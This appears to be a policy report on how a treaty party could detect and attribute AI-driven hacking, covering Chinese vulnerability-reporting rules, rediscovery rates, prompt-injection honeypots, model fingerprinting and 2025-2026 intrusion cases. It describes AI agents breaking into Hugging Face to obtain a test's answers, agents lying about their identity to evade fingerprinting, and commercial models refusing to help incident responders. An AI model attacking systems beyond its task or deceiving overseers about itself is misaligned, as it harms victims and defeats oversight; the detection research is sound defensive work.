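China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not release exploit code, and they may publish a flaw before a patch exists only if they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. The government therefore normally learns of a flaw while it is still a zero-day.

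Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must share the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose database partners can also access them. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's civilian intelligence service. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

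The MSS also runs its own database, which had 151 supporting companies in 2023. Top-tier members must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. By adding up the minimum requirements for all members, Cary and Del Rosso estimated that the companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Outsiders can't count the flaws actually submitted, but the estimate still gives a treaty party a rough baseline for human work of about 1.6 flaws per researcher per year. If the MSS raised the quotas sharply without requiring more researchers, that would be a hint that the companies had automated the search.

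It is unclear exactly who has to obey the 2021 rule. Scott and colleagues suspect that the vagueness is partly deliberate, because it lets officials enforce the rule when it suits them. The best-known case involves Alibaba Cloud. In November 2021, one of its researchers followed ordinary coordinated disclosure practice by privately telling the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in an enormous number of programs. A month later, the Chinese ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't told the ministry about the flaw promptly.

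The ministry may have relied on the partnership contract instead of the new regulation, but other Chinese companies could draw the same lesson either way. A Chinese AI developer that used its model to find flaws in foreign software would have good reason to tell the ministry about them. It could still report the flaws to the software's makers and receive public credit after they were patched. Public credit to a Chinese company therefore doesn't show that the state missed its chance to use the flaw.

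### What happened to Chinese credits

If the rule had diverted discoveries from software suppliers to the state, the suppliers should have credited Chinese researchers less often. Scott and colleagues looked for this change in five suppliers' acknowledgements at three dates: the first public draft of the reporting requirement in July 2020, the regulation's publication in July 2021, and its entry into force that September. They found no significant effect at Apple or VMware, and one of the other three had never credited an identifiable Chinese organisation.

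Microsoft's records show a steep fall in credits to Chinese organisations, but it came more than a year before the rule took effect. Credits dropped from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July 2020 and then stayed near that level. A statistical model based on earlier months and on credits to everyone else predicted about 27 a month after the fall, but the actual average was about 11.

Nearly all the drop came from one company, Qihoo 360, which had 691 credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the foreign organisations on it. Scott and colleagues think this explains the fall better than the Chinese draft does. Microsoft's unattributed credits rose by a similar amount at about the same time, so some of the missing finds may still have reached Microsoft without Qihoo's name on them.

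The study therefore supports the general idea that credits depend on law as well as skill, but it was American law that seems to have mattered. The study doesn't show that the Chinese regulation reduced credits, though it was published only a year after the regulation took effect and could have missed a delayed effect.

Chinese teams dominated the big international hacking contests until 2018, when their government stopped them from attending. Anyone judging Chinese ability from the results would have concluded that it collapsed within a year, although the researchers presumably knew as much as before.

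Cary and Del Rosso later found that a public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, which had listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, listed only ten in 2022. Its operators were probably waiting for patches, as the rule requires. If the ministry had been passing flaws on to manufacturers, however, patches and publications should have followed eventually. At least one foreign company that reported flaws in its own products to the ministry also said it was receiving far fewer reports from China.

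Publication delays can also hint at what a rival is keeping secret. In 2017 Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, found evidence that the MSS was late to publish the most serious software flaws in its database, probably so that its hackers could use them first. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the MSS then erased the site's historical data. A treaty party that finds a similar pattern would do well to save copies of the data and keep the finding secret.

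### How often other people find the same flaw

Rediscovery happens when someone independently finds a flaw that another party already knows about. If it is common, the flaws a rival is hiding will keep turning up in other people's reports, but if it is rare, the rival can hold them for years without any outward sign.

The usual figures for how often different parties find the same flaw come from two 2017 studies. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined just over 200 zero-days from a private research group. In a typical year, the public discovered about 5.76% of the flaws that the group was keeping secret. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the bug records of four open-source projects, mostly for high or critical flaws, and counted how many flaws more than one finder had reported.

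If others have a chance r of rediscovering a flaw each year, it stays secret for t years with probability (1-r)^t, and someone else finds it within that time with probability 1-(1-r)^t.

| Source of the rate | Flaws found more than once | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, private collection | Not comparable | 5.76% | 16% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 195 of 1,798 | 10.8% | 29% |
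| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 66 of 472 | 14.0% | 36% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 77 of 352 | 21.9% | 52% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four projects | 340 of 2,679 | 12.7% | 33% |

The fourth project, OpenSSL, had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records are incomplete. They list only one finder for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that researchers at Google and at a Finnish company discovered within days of each other.

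The percentages agree with the counts, but Herr and colleagues' figures are only loosely yearly rates. People rarely report a flaw that already has a patch, so the records can capture a second discovery only between the first report and the fix, which may be weeks apart. The chance of a second discovery also changes over time. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month and 10.2% within a year. If the first month's pace had continued, the yearly figure would have been about 58%. Less than 1% of RAND's flaws were rediscovered in the first 90 days, whereas a constant rate of 5.76% a year would give about 1.5%. In Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), Ablon cautioned that the choice of time interval can significantly change the rate. The three-year figures are best treated as rough guides.

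The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* gives a higher range, 15 to 20%, from the July 2017 version of Herr and colleagues' paper. They corrected the paper in October, after realising that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

RAND's rate is probably the better starting point for estimating a state's secret stock, because the flaws RAND studied came from people who build exploits for use. Herr and colleagues' sample includes many flaws that no spy would want. But RAND's rate covers only flaws that became public, so it misses any that a second intelligence service found and also kept secret.

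Both studies predate AI-driven discovery. Many models searching the same popular programs ought to make rediscovery more common. The 18 findings that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic may be examples, but calculating a yearly rate from them would require knowing how many other secret flaws there were and how long each had been secret. Models may also find so many obscure flaws that any particular one remains unlikely to be found twice. If AI did raise the rate to a hypothetical 50% a year, other people would find seven out of eight secret flaws within three years, and hoarding them would make much less sense.

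Flaws can also disappear without anyone rediscovering them. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits in RAND's collection lasted less than 18 months before a patch or an upgrade made them useless, while another quarter lasted a decade or more. Rediscovery alone, at 5.76% a year, would have removed fewer than 9% in the first 18 months.

### From rediscovery to the size of a stockpile

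In principle, investigators could use the rediscovery rate to estimate how many flaws a rival is keeping secret. Suppose that six times in a year, outside researchers report a new flaw and investigators then find in old logs that the rival was already using it. If researchers rediscover 5.76% of the rival's secret flaws each year, the rival was holding about 6 / 0.0576 = 104. At Android's rate of 21.9%, it was holding about 27. Both numbers are probably too low, because old logs can reveal only flaws that the rival has used.

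Herr and colleagues tried a similar estimate for the United States. In the July version of their paper, they combined their rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government was withholding might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this from the revision because no public research has shown how government-held flaws differ from those in bug databases. A treaty party would have the same difficulty with a rival's stock, and a greater one if an AI had found the flaws.

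Leaks occasionally provide a check. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools that included five serious vulnerabilities. Someone had already caught one of the five (20%) in use, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues advise scepticism about that rate because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent.

### Zero-days caught in use

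A state gives up some secrecy whenever it attacks with a zero-day. Defenders who catch the attack may recover the exploit, and if they can attribute the intrusion, they learn that a particular group knew about the flaw. This evidence comes from the vulnerabilities the rival kept secret and doesn't depend on its willingness to publish.

The number of zero-days that defenders catch in a year is a poor guide to how many the rival has, because it also depends on how often the rival attacks, whether it needs a zero-day to get in, and how closely defenders are looking. A state with 2,000 secret flaws might use 20 of them, and better detection would raise the count even if the state had discovered nothing new.

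Law can also raise the zero-day count. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2022 Microsoft report that found Chinese groups using more zero-days and called this a likely result of the 48-hour rule. They caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. But if Microsoft was right, the increase came from the state gaining access to flaws that people were already finding, and a treaty party would have been wrong to take it as a sign of better discovery.

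An increase in the flaws a rival exploits would be better evidence of AI if more discoveries by human researchers couldn't easily explain it. For instance, a group might suddenly exploit flaws in many unrelated kinds of software, or repeatedly attack new code within days of its release. A large, well-funded human team could still do some of this, so the pace and breadth of the attacks would have to exceed what the rival's known workforce could manage.

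The exploit code may itself look AI-written. Language models often explain their code in long comments and lay it out like a textbook example, and they sometimes refer to a function or severity score that doesn't exist. Attackers seldom have a reason to explain their code to their targets, so these features suggest that a model wrote it, especially the invented references. But a person can imitate the style, and an attacker can delete comments in seconds, so the absence of these features is almost no evidence that people wrote the code.

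An analyst who correctly judges that an AI wrote the code still may not know who found the flaw. A researcher could find the flaw by hand and ask a model to write the exploit. The model could also come from another country, as it did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

### Overlap with a state's own discoveries

A treaty party with a capable model of its own can compare its finds directly with the rival's. It keeps a dated list of undisclosed flaws that its model has found, and checks the list whenever it captures a zero-day from the rival. Suppose it has captured 20 zero-days and its model had already found 8 of them. This suggests that its model has found about 40% of the flaws the rival has found, but with so few cases the 95% interval is wide, from about 22% to 61%.

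The list has to be older than the captures, or the model might have had access to reports of the flaws. The flaws also have to be undisclosed, so the party has a reason to withhold its own discoveries. A backlog like Anthropic's might work just as well without deliberate hoarding.

The party can't infer the size of the rival's stock from the 40%. The rival could have 20 secret flaws or 2,000, since the party knows only about those that the rival chose to use and defenders caught. Those flaws may be unusually easy to find, or the ones whose loss would hurt the rival least.

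The overlap also doesn't show that an AI found the flaws. The party's model might have found 8 of the 20 because any competent searcher would have. Researchers concentrate on the same widely used programs, and Herr and colleagues point out that many rediscoveries come from people using similar or even identical tools. Two groups of people found Heartbleed almost simultaneously in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years. If a modern model found it too, that would be no reason to think that either group had used AI.

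The party could make the result more informative by also testing its model on a comparison group of older zero-days that people certainly found and that the model had not learned about in training. If the model found 40% of those too, the overlap would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and would not help distinguish AI discoveries from human ones.

Suppose instead that the model finds 20% of flaws discovered by people and 50% of those discovered by other AI systems, both invented figures. The model would then be about 5.4 times as likely to find exactly 8 of 20 flaws if AI had discovered all 20 as if people had. Finding 8 would therefore raise an initial 30% estimate that AI discovered them to about 70%. The calculation treats the 20 flaws as independent, but flaws from one campaign often come from the same team searching the same product. It also ignores teams that combine people and AI,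 which are probably the most realistic case.

A small overlap isn't reassuring either. The rival may rely on skilled people who look in places the party's model doesn't cover, but it may also have a better model that finds flaws the party's model misses.

### Rivals that publish and rivals that report to the state

Public records are most useful for watching a rival whose companies want recognition. The records appear late and are badly incomplete, as Project Glasswing showed, but a company that has advertised its earlier discoveries would probably advertise a much better model too. If it suddenly stopped publishing, a treaty party would have reason to ask why. The cause might be a trade sanction, as it probably was for Qihoo, or a new arrangement with the government.

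When companies give their discoveries to the state, equally capable companies may leave hardly any public trace. In the earlier invented example of a secretive developer, a period without reports lowered the estimate only from 30% to 29%. The treaty party then depends on captured attacks, but the rival decides when to attack, and a state that saved its AI's best discoveries for a war would reveal almost none of them beforehand.

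China may also have been preparing for years to use a model that can find flaws at an expert level. *Robot Hacking Games*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Chinese competitions in finding and exploiting flaws automatically. A team from a military university won the first in 2017, and within two years the armed forces were running their own competitions, which put them in a good position to pick out the best tools. This makes it more likely that the state would hear about an expert-level Chinese model early and put it to use, though it isn't evidence that such a model exists.

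Few countries fit either description completely. The United States keeps some flaws secret, and Chinese companies are still publicly credited with finding flaws. A treaty party therefore needs to estimate separately for each developer how likely its discoveries are to become public. If it expected a company that supplies the MSS to disclose discoveries as often as Anthropic does, it would mistake the company's silence for a lack of ability.

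## Telling from the evidence of an intrusion whether an AI carried it out

A treaty party that relies on captured attacks has to determine what carried them out. Its investigators usually start with logs, which record the requests a victim's computers received and the commands they ran. These logs don't include the attacker's instructions to a model or the model's replies, which stay on the attacker's side. Investigators can often tell from the logs alone that an attack was automated, but it is harder to tell whether an AI chose the steps, which model it was, who was using it and how much a person directed it.

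### Signs of automation

Speed usually shows whether a program was involved, because a person needs seconds to read a result and type the next command, while a program needs a fraction of a second. Netwrix's *System logs* (2026), a post from a company that sells monitoring software, lists the signs people associate with an AI agent: it moves fast and wastes little effort, resends a failed command with corrected syntax almost at once, and fills the logs with far more entries than a person would. An agent can also work on several machines in parallel.

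Ordinary attack tools do all of this too. The program sqlmap, which attacks databases through web forms, tries variations of an input until one works, which can look in a log like an AI correcting its mistakes. Nmap, which maps the machines and services on a network, sends requests with mechanical regularity and can contact many machines at once. Someone using Burp Suite, a toolkit for testing websites, can look as quick and tidy as an AI agent.

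Security practitioners cited by Netwrix doubt that behaviour alone can reliably distinguish an agent from a script. They would want a record of which program started which. But that record reveals the agent's harness only if the harness ran on a computer investigators can examine, and an attacker can run it elsewhere.

### Signs that an AI chose the steps

Unlike a script, an AI reads the result of each step and decides what to try next. LimaCharlie, another security company, describes agents as faster than people but slower than scripts, with irregular pauses and changes of approach after a failure. Changes of approach are a better sign of an AI than speed, because a simple script can't respond to a situation its author didn't foresee. But a skilled person who runs one script after another also produces bursts of machine speed, with pauses for thought between them.

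Harmless AI agents now leave the same signs as AI intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts from June 2026 that coding agents set off on customers' Windows computers. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a legitimate Python installer from python.org using certutil, a certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. After security software blocked it, Codex tried several variations, and about ten minutes later it switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that attackers misuse this way. According to Sophos, switching tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but coding agents now do it routinely. Investigators who find signs of an AI on a victim's computer therefore have to rule out the victim's own AI agents.

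A more direct test is to show the attacker something that only a reader of language would respond to. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe an early attempt that began in 2024. They built a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. It imitated a badly secured server that accepted logins over SSH, the standard way to control a remote computer. The login banner, the output of common commands and some of the files contained instructions for a language model (a prompt injection). One instruction told the reader to run a made-up command followed by the name of the first US president.

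An ordinary script would ignore the injected instruction, but a person could follow it, so Reworr and Volkov also tested attackers' speed. In their laboratory, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read, understand and type. They counted an attacker as a potential AI agent if it followed the instruction, and as a confirmed one if it also replied quickly.

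They ran the honeypot at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it sensitive-sounding domain names and had it listed on search engines that hackers use. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which 8, or about one in a million, looked like possible AI agents.

Most ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds. The speed test could therefore help rule out people, but only the injection separated agents from scripts. In one session that Reworr and Volkov published, the attacker followed the injections but often took more than ten seconds between commands. They thought the attacker was probably a person playing along, although they couldn't exclude a slow agent. Slowness is even weaker evidence of a person today, because many newer models reason at length before they act.

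The honeypot also missed any agent that ignored the injection, so the count of 8 is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Reworr and Volkov warn that it covered a narrow slice of internet traffic and would not have attracted the more sophisticated attackers who target states and other well-secured organizations. A treaty party cares most about those attackers.

Newer models recognise such injections. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on a standard injection with an instruction to report the model's name to a certain address. Over 30 runs the agents sent 27 reports, but none contained the agent's own name. In every run that the team could assess, the agent identified the text as a prompt injection while it was still attacking, and in 12 of 21 it then called the machine a honeypot or trap. An injection can still reveal that something is reading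 the text, but it also warns the attacker.

*FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with people as both booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. Most of these signals would be missing from the kind of intrusion that matters here, because an intruder who sends commands to a server doesn't scroll or move a mouse there.

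The clearest proof of AI use often comes from an attacker's carelessness. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) calls one case unusual because the attacker's development framework was still on a device the company could examine. In many other incidents, AI assistance leaves no sign in the data that security companies collect, so there are probably more AI-assisted attacks than these companies can demonstrate. State hackers are presumably among the least likely to leave their tools behind.

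### How often an AI alarm would be right

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if few attackers are AI agents. Suppose a network of honeypots records a million sessions, 10 of them run by AI agents. A detector that catches 90% of AI sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 9 AI sessions and about 1,000 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms will be correct.

The detector itself is excellent. An alarm is 900 times as probable from an AI session as from any other (0.9 / 0.001), which is a far higher likelihood ratio than any of the earlier examples had. It still can't overcome a starting probability of one in 100,000. With the same detector, the result depends on how common AI attackers are:

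| AI-run sessions per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |

The first row is close to what Reworr and Volkov found. The share is surely higher now, so their count shouldn't serve as a current base rate, but anyone setting up such a network for a treaty has to estimate the share before interpreting any alarm. Reducing false alarms is also more useful than catching more agents. In the 10-session example, catching all ten would still leave about 99 of every 100 alarms false, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would make 90% of alarms correct.

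The base-rate problem is much smaller when investigators study one serious intrusion. They may already think there is a 30% chance that an AI ran it, and an alarm from the same detector would raise that to 99.7%. But this assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be optimistic here because the alternative to an AI is now a team of skilled people with good tools rather than a crude bot. If 10% of intrusions by such teams set off the detector, an alarm would raise the estimate to only 79%.

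### Which model attacked

Fingerprinting means using an attack's behaviour to infer which model or harness is behind it. This was unnecessary in one campaign, where Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 identified both from files the attacker had accidentally exposed. Without such files, investigators have to compare the attack with attacks by models they already know.

*Trace* (2026), by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, identifies the model family behind an attack from the commands that AI agents typed on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that the system named the right family in 98% of sessions. It had only seven models to choose from, one from each family. The agents all attacked in the same scenario, and the test sessions came from the same mix as the training sessions. The result shows that models type commands in recognisable patterns, but it is little evidence of how well the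 method would work on a new task or on two models from the same family.

*Say Shibboleth* tested a broader range of conditions. Pasquini and colleagues designed decoy services that gave attackers something valuable only if they behaved in a revealing way. They call each point where the attacker must supply an input a gate. A login is a gate, but investigators can learn little about a model from a username and much more from a paragraph of free text.

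They score each gate by the average total variation distance over all pairs of attackers. This distance measures how differently two attackers behave. Each attacker has some probability of producing an input with a given feature, and the distance is the largest gap between the two attackers' probabilities for any feature. If one model opens 70% of its log entries with the words "Change window", another opens 20% that way, and they otherwise write alike, the distance between them is 0.5. An investigator who thinks the two models equally likely before seeing an entry can then guess its writer correctly 75% of the time. The investigator would be right half the time at a distance of 0 and every time at a distance of 1.

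Nobody can calculate that score exactly, so the team estimated it by simulation. One AI designed a decoy and others attacked it. Another AI then tried to sort the recorded attacks by attacker. Afterwards, the team asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected a trap, and used their answers to revise the decoy.

The four finished decoys imitate services that a company might run:

- A server that gives AI agents access to tools holds keys for managing electrical substations. It opens only to a client that names its model, and releases the keys only after the client has written a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note.
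- A desk for approving technical changes asks for the model and the harness, then for a written plan in several sections.
- An SSH server asks for both names before it allows certain commands.
- A controller for a fleet of machines asks for no names and reveals the harness through its handling of data and delays.

Fifteen models attacked the decoys, mostly in three popular harnesses, with goals ranging from finding vulnerabilities to stealing passwords. Asking the agents for their model's name worked surprisingly well, even though they often gave false ones. Thirteen of the 15 models at some point gave the name of the same retired version of Claude. The team therefore kept a list of retired models and obvious placeholders, and accepted the first valid name that wasn't on it. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

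For agents that gave no usable name, the team turned to writing style. Their program breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the less common ones, and finds the known model whose average pattern is closest. These are the results for the two decoys that collected both kinds of evidence:

| Evidence used | Substation keys | Change desk |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent gave | 88% | 90% |
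| Writing style alone | 45% | 54% |
| Name, or style if there was no valid name | 91% | 92% |

Style alone identified the right model about half the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 15 models, so it does carry information. But it added only two or three percentage points to the accuracy achieved from the names agents gave. The overall accuracy of about 90% comes mainly from agents telling the truth about themselves. That accuracy held up on a harness or a task that the program had not learned from, largely because the names didn't depend on either. When the substation decoy was the unfamiliar task, style alone was right only 36% of the time.

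Pasquini and colleagues then instructed six of the models to hide their identity and give a particular false name, which they did in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%, as did the combined method's accuracy, because that method accepts any valid name. Accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Both figures are higher than the 54% in the table, but this test used fewer models and a single task, so it doesn't show that lying agents are easier to recognise.

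The team proposes accepting a name only if it already has samples of that model's writing. This rule would have raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%, because the team had no samples from any of the three falsely named models and the program would always have fallen back on style. Attackers who know about a fingerprinting method will probably look for ways around it.

Harnesses leave a different kind of evidence. Some hide passwords and similar secrets from the model, each in its own way. The fleet controller leaks three credentials in different formats, and the one that appears in a later login, whole or shortened, shows which harness could have handled it. The decoy also delays one answer for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out. Another sign is whether several requests arrive together or one at a time. These signs identified the right harness, out of four, in 92% of runs.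 About half of those successes relied on evidence that the model could also have produced by itself. Claude Opus 5 ran in only one of the harnesses, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of that model from the effect of its harness.

For a treaty party, the study's biggest gap is that it included only attacks run by an AI. The 90% figure is the chance of naming the right model once an AI is known to be involved. The study doesn't report how often the method would wrongly attribute an attack by a person or an ordinary script to a model, which is required for the base-rate calculation.

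### A model that nobody outside has seen

Investigators can usually collect samples from open-weight models and from models on general sale. They can't do so for a rival's unreleased model.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 models that operate web browsers, distinguishes two versions of the identification problem. In the closed-set version, the attacker must be one of the models the investigator already knows. In the open-set version, the program that identifies the model must also be able to answer "unknown", which the study tests by leaving out one model at a time. This study too assumes that somebody has already established that the visitor is an AI agent.

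Pasquini and colleagues also call their method open-set, but they mean that investigators can add a new model from a few sample attacks without retraining the program. Their style comparison always returns the closest known model, so it would misidentify a rival's secret model as whichever known model writes most like it. That could well be an older public model from the same developer, in which case the treaty party would conclude that the rival had used something already on the market. This would be a serious mistake, because the party would be reassured by what was actually evidence of a new model.

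The experiment also didn't test the models that matter most. Pasquini and colleagues explain that the most capable commercial models refused the attack tasks, and that the team could include Claude Opus 5 only because it had joined a special access programme. Results from models that a laboratory can easily get to carry out attacks may not apply to a model that a state has trained or adapted to do so.

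An agent running an unfamiliar model could still reveal the model's name. In a small trial on the open internet, the decoys recorded an attack and attributed it to DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the experiment. Style comparison could not have identified a model without samples of it, so the agent must have supplied the name. If an agent gave a name that matched no public model, a treaty party would have good reason to ask questions. But it wouldn't know whether the name was real, and it couldn't judge the model's capability from the name alone.

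A party could keep the text and commands from an unidentified attacker and compare them with the rival's models as they are released. A close match would suggest that the rival had been using a model months before its release. Comparing unidentified attacks with each other could suggest that the same unknown model was behind several of them. Both comparisons would help a party judge whether a rival had kept its word, but one that has to wait for a model's release comes too late to stop that model's training.

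### From a model to a state

Identifying the model or harness used in an attack doesn't identify the attacker. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Chinese state hackers used an American model. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an open-source attack framework called ARTEX came out in July 2026 and that both criminals and spies were using it by late August. Correctly recognising ARTEX would therefore have given an investigator almost no information about who was behind the attack.

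Recognising an unreleased model would reveal more about who was behind an intrusion than recognising a released one, since only the developer, its chosen partners or a thief could be using it. But outsiders are least able to recognise unreleased models.

Analysts normally identify an attacker by combining several weak clues. Conscia, a security company, lists the servers an attacker uses, the malware, the choice of targets, working hours, traces of language, the way commands are written, and past behaviour. As AI agents take over more of an operation, some of these clues reflect the software instead of the people using it. For example, an agent's command style comes from its training, and an agent can work at any hour.

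In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested how far the behavioural clues would fail. They told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to act as each of five known state hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean). Its instructions came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups known to use them. The agents attacked two simulated networks, each with an AI defender, in 20 runs.

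According to Balassone and colleagues, whichever group the model was imitating, every run began with scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. Differences between the groups appeared only later, in the ten runs on the simulated company network where the attacker got far enough. In eight of those ten, the agent took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing computers, and used it to control them. None of the five groups' profiles includes that behaviour. Such behaviour would hide which group was attacking, but it might help to identify the model or the harness.

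On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used also appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that observers could plausibly mistake the simulated attackers for the real groups, and that almost anyone could now impersonate a state. The percentages don't fully support these conclusions, because different groups share many techniques and a run could match another group's profile nearly as well as the one it was given. The runs also used at most about a third of the documented techniques that were possible on those networks. They included no custom malware, encrypted control channels or attempts to remove traces, all of which investigators would look for.

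A list of techniques was already weak evidence for naming the state behind an intrusion, and it becomes weaker once anyone can give an agent a chosen group's public profile to imitate. A treaty party should put more weight on clues that the model doesn't control, such as who paid for the servers, who benefits from the stolen data, and what its own intelligence services have overheard. Those clues identify only the attacker, and they don't show who trained the model.

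### How much a person directed

The autonomous-attack threshold depends on this question more than on any of the others, and the logs are least helpful in answering it. If an intruder reads dozens of different results and responds sensibly to each within a few seconds, investigators can conclude that a person didn't choose each command, because no one could have kept up. But they can't tell from the logs whether a person approved each stage. Approval may take one keystroke on the attacker's computer, and the victim receives the same commands with or without it.

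A pause in activity may mean that the operator was reviewing results, but it may equally mean that the model was reasoning or that the program was waiting for a slow scan to finish. Activity that continues day and night without a break suggests little supervision, unless a team is working in shifts. Anthropic, whose model the attackers were using, estimated AI's share of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, but a victim has no comparable way to make such an estimate.

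Balassone and colleagues' experiment shows that there may be little time to observe an attack. The agents received a starting point and objectives, then worked without further direction for up to five and a half hours. In one run, the attacker took full control of the company network in 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed. A human operator could have approved three or four stages in that time without noticeably lengthening the attack.

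The outcome also depended heavily on the target. The same model compromised the company network, where many tools still had their preset passwords, in all ten runs. The other network represented a hospital and a government agency with strict barriers between their parts. The agents took over no machines there in nine of ten runs, and in the tenth they took over two after the defender had stopped working. Depending on which set of attacks it saw, a state might think that the model had crossed the threshold or that it was nowhere near. Investigators need to know how well defended the victim was before they can treat an intrusion as evidence of a crossing.

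## What victims and governments could tell in the AI intrusions of 2025 and 2026

Real intrusions show how well outsiders make these judgements in practice. Since late 2025, victims, security companies and AI developers have published accounts of several attacks in which AI agents carried out much of the operation. The accounts differ in who noticed the attack first, how long that took, whether the observer recognised an AI, and whether anyone identified the model's developer without the developer's help. Observers often recognised that an AI was involved but seldom worked out whose it was. Their clearest success came in a case where the attacker had left his files open to the internet.

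### Hugging Face, July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case because the victim, the developer and several outsiders have all described it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July, so it noticed them within about two days.

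Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an automated system detected the break-in from several related signals. The system uses a language model to sort the company's security alerts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it lost some time over the weekend.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it was confident that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish. Its evidence included more than 17,000 recorded events, later put at about 17,600, which averages one action every 22 seconds over the campaign's roughly 108 hours. A team working in shifts could keep up that pace, so the total alone doesn't prove that an AI was responsible. Hugging Face also saw the actions coming from a swarm of short-lived machines, and the software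 behind them looked like a harness for security research.

Few victims would have such a full record. According to SC Media, investigators rebuilt the sequence partly from the agents' own logs, which they recovered from an outside service the agents had used as a base.

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse the events in hours instead of the days it would normally take. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. A victim without a suitable model might have needed days longer to understand what had attacked it.

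Hugging Face still didn't know which model that was. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards, but both guesses were wrong. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that the company had not publicly named the attacker or the kind of model.

A day later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, which had been trying to get the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An investigator who had recognised GPT-5.6 Sol from its behaviour might well have stopped there and missed the more capable prototype.

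OpenAI linked itself to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a talk the company gave in August. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July it found suspicious activity in its own research systems. It realised that it was the source only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

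The victim had therefore noticed the attack about six days before the developer did. OpenAI's technical report also describes earlier alerts, on 27 June and 5 July, that its agents were misbehaving during the same kind of test. After the first alert, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A developer can fail to report an intrusion because it doesn't know about it, and a treaty party could easily mistake that silence for concealment.

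A developer that wanted to hide a threshold crossing could have avoided the conversation about credentials. Hugging Face would then have been able to describe the AI attacker well but not identify it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and investigators with the legal power to demand the outside services' records might eventually have traced the connections back to OpenAI. A foreign government couldn't have demanded those records and would have had to get them through its own intelligence services.

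### What the agents left in public

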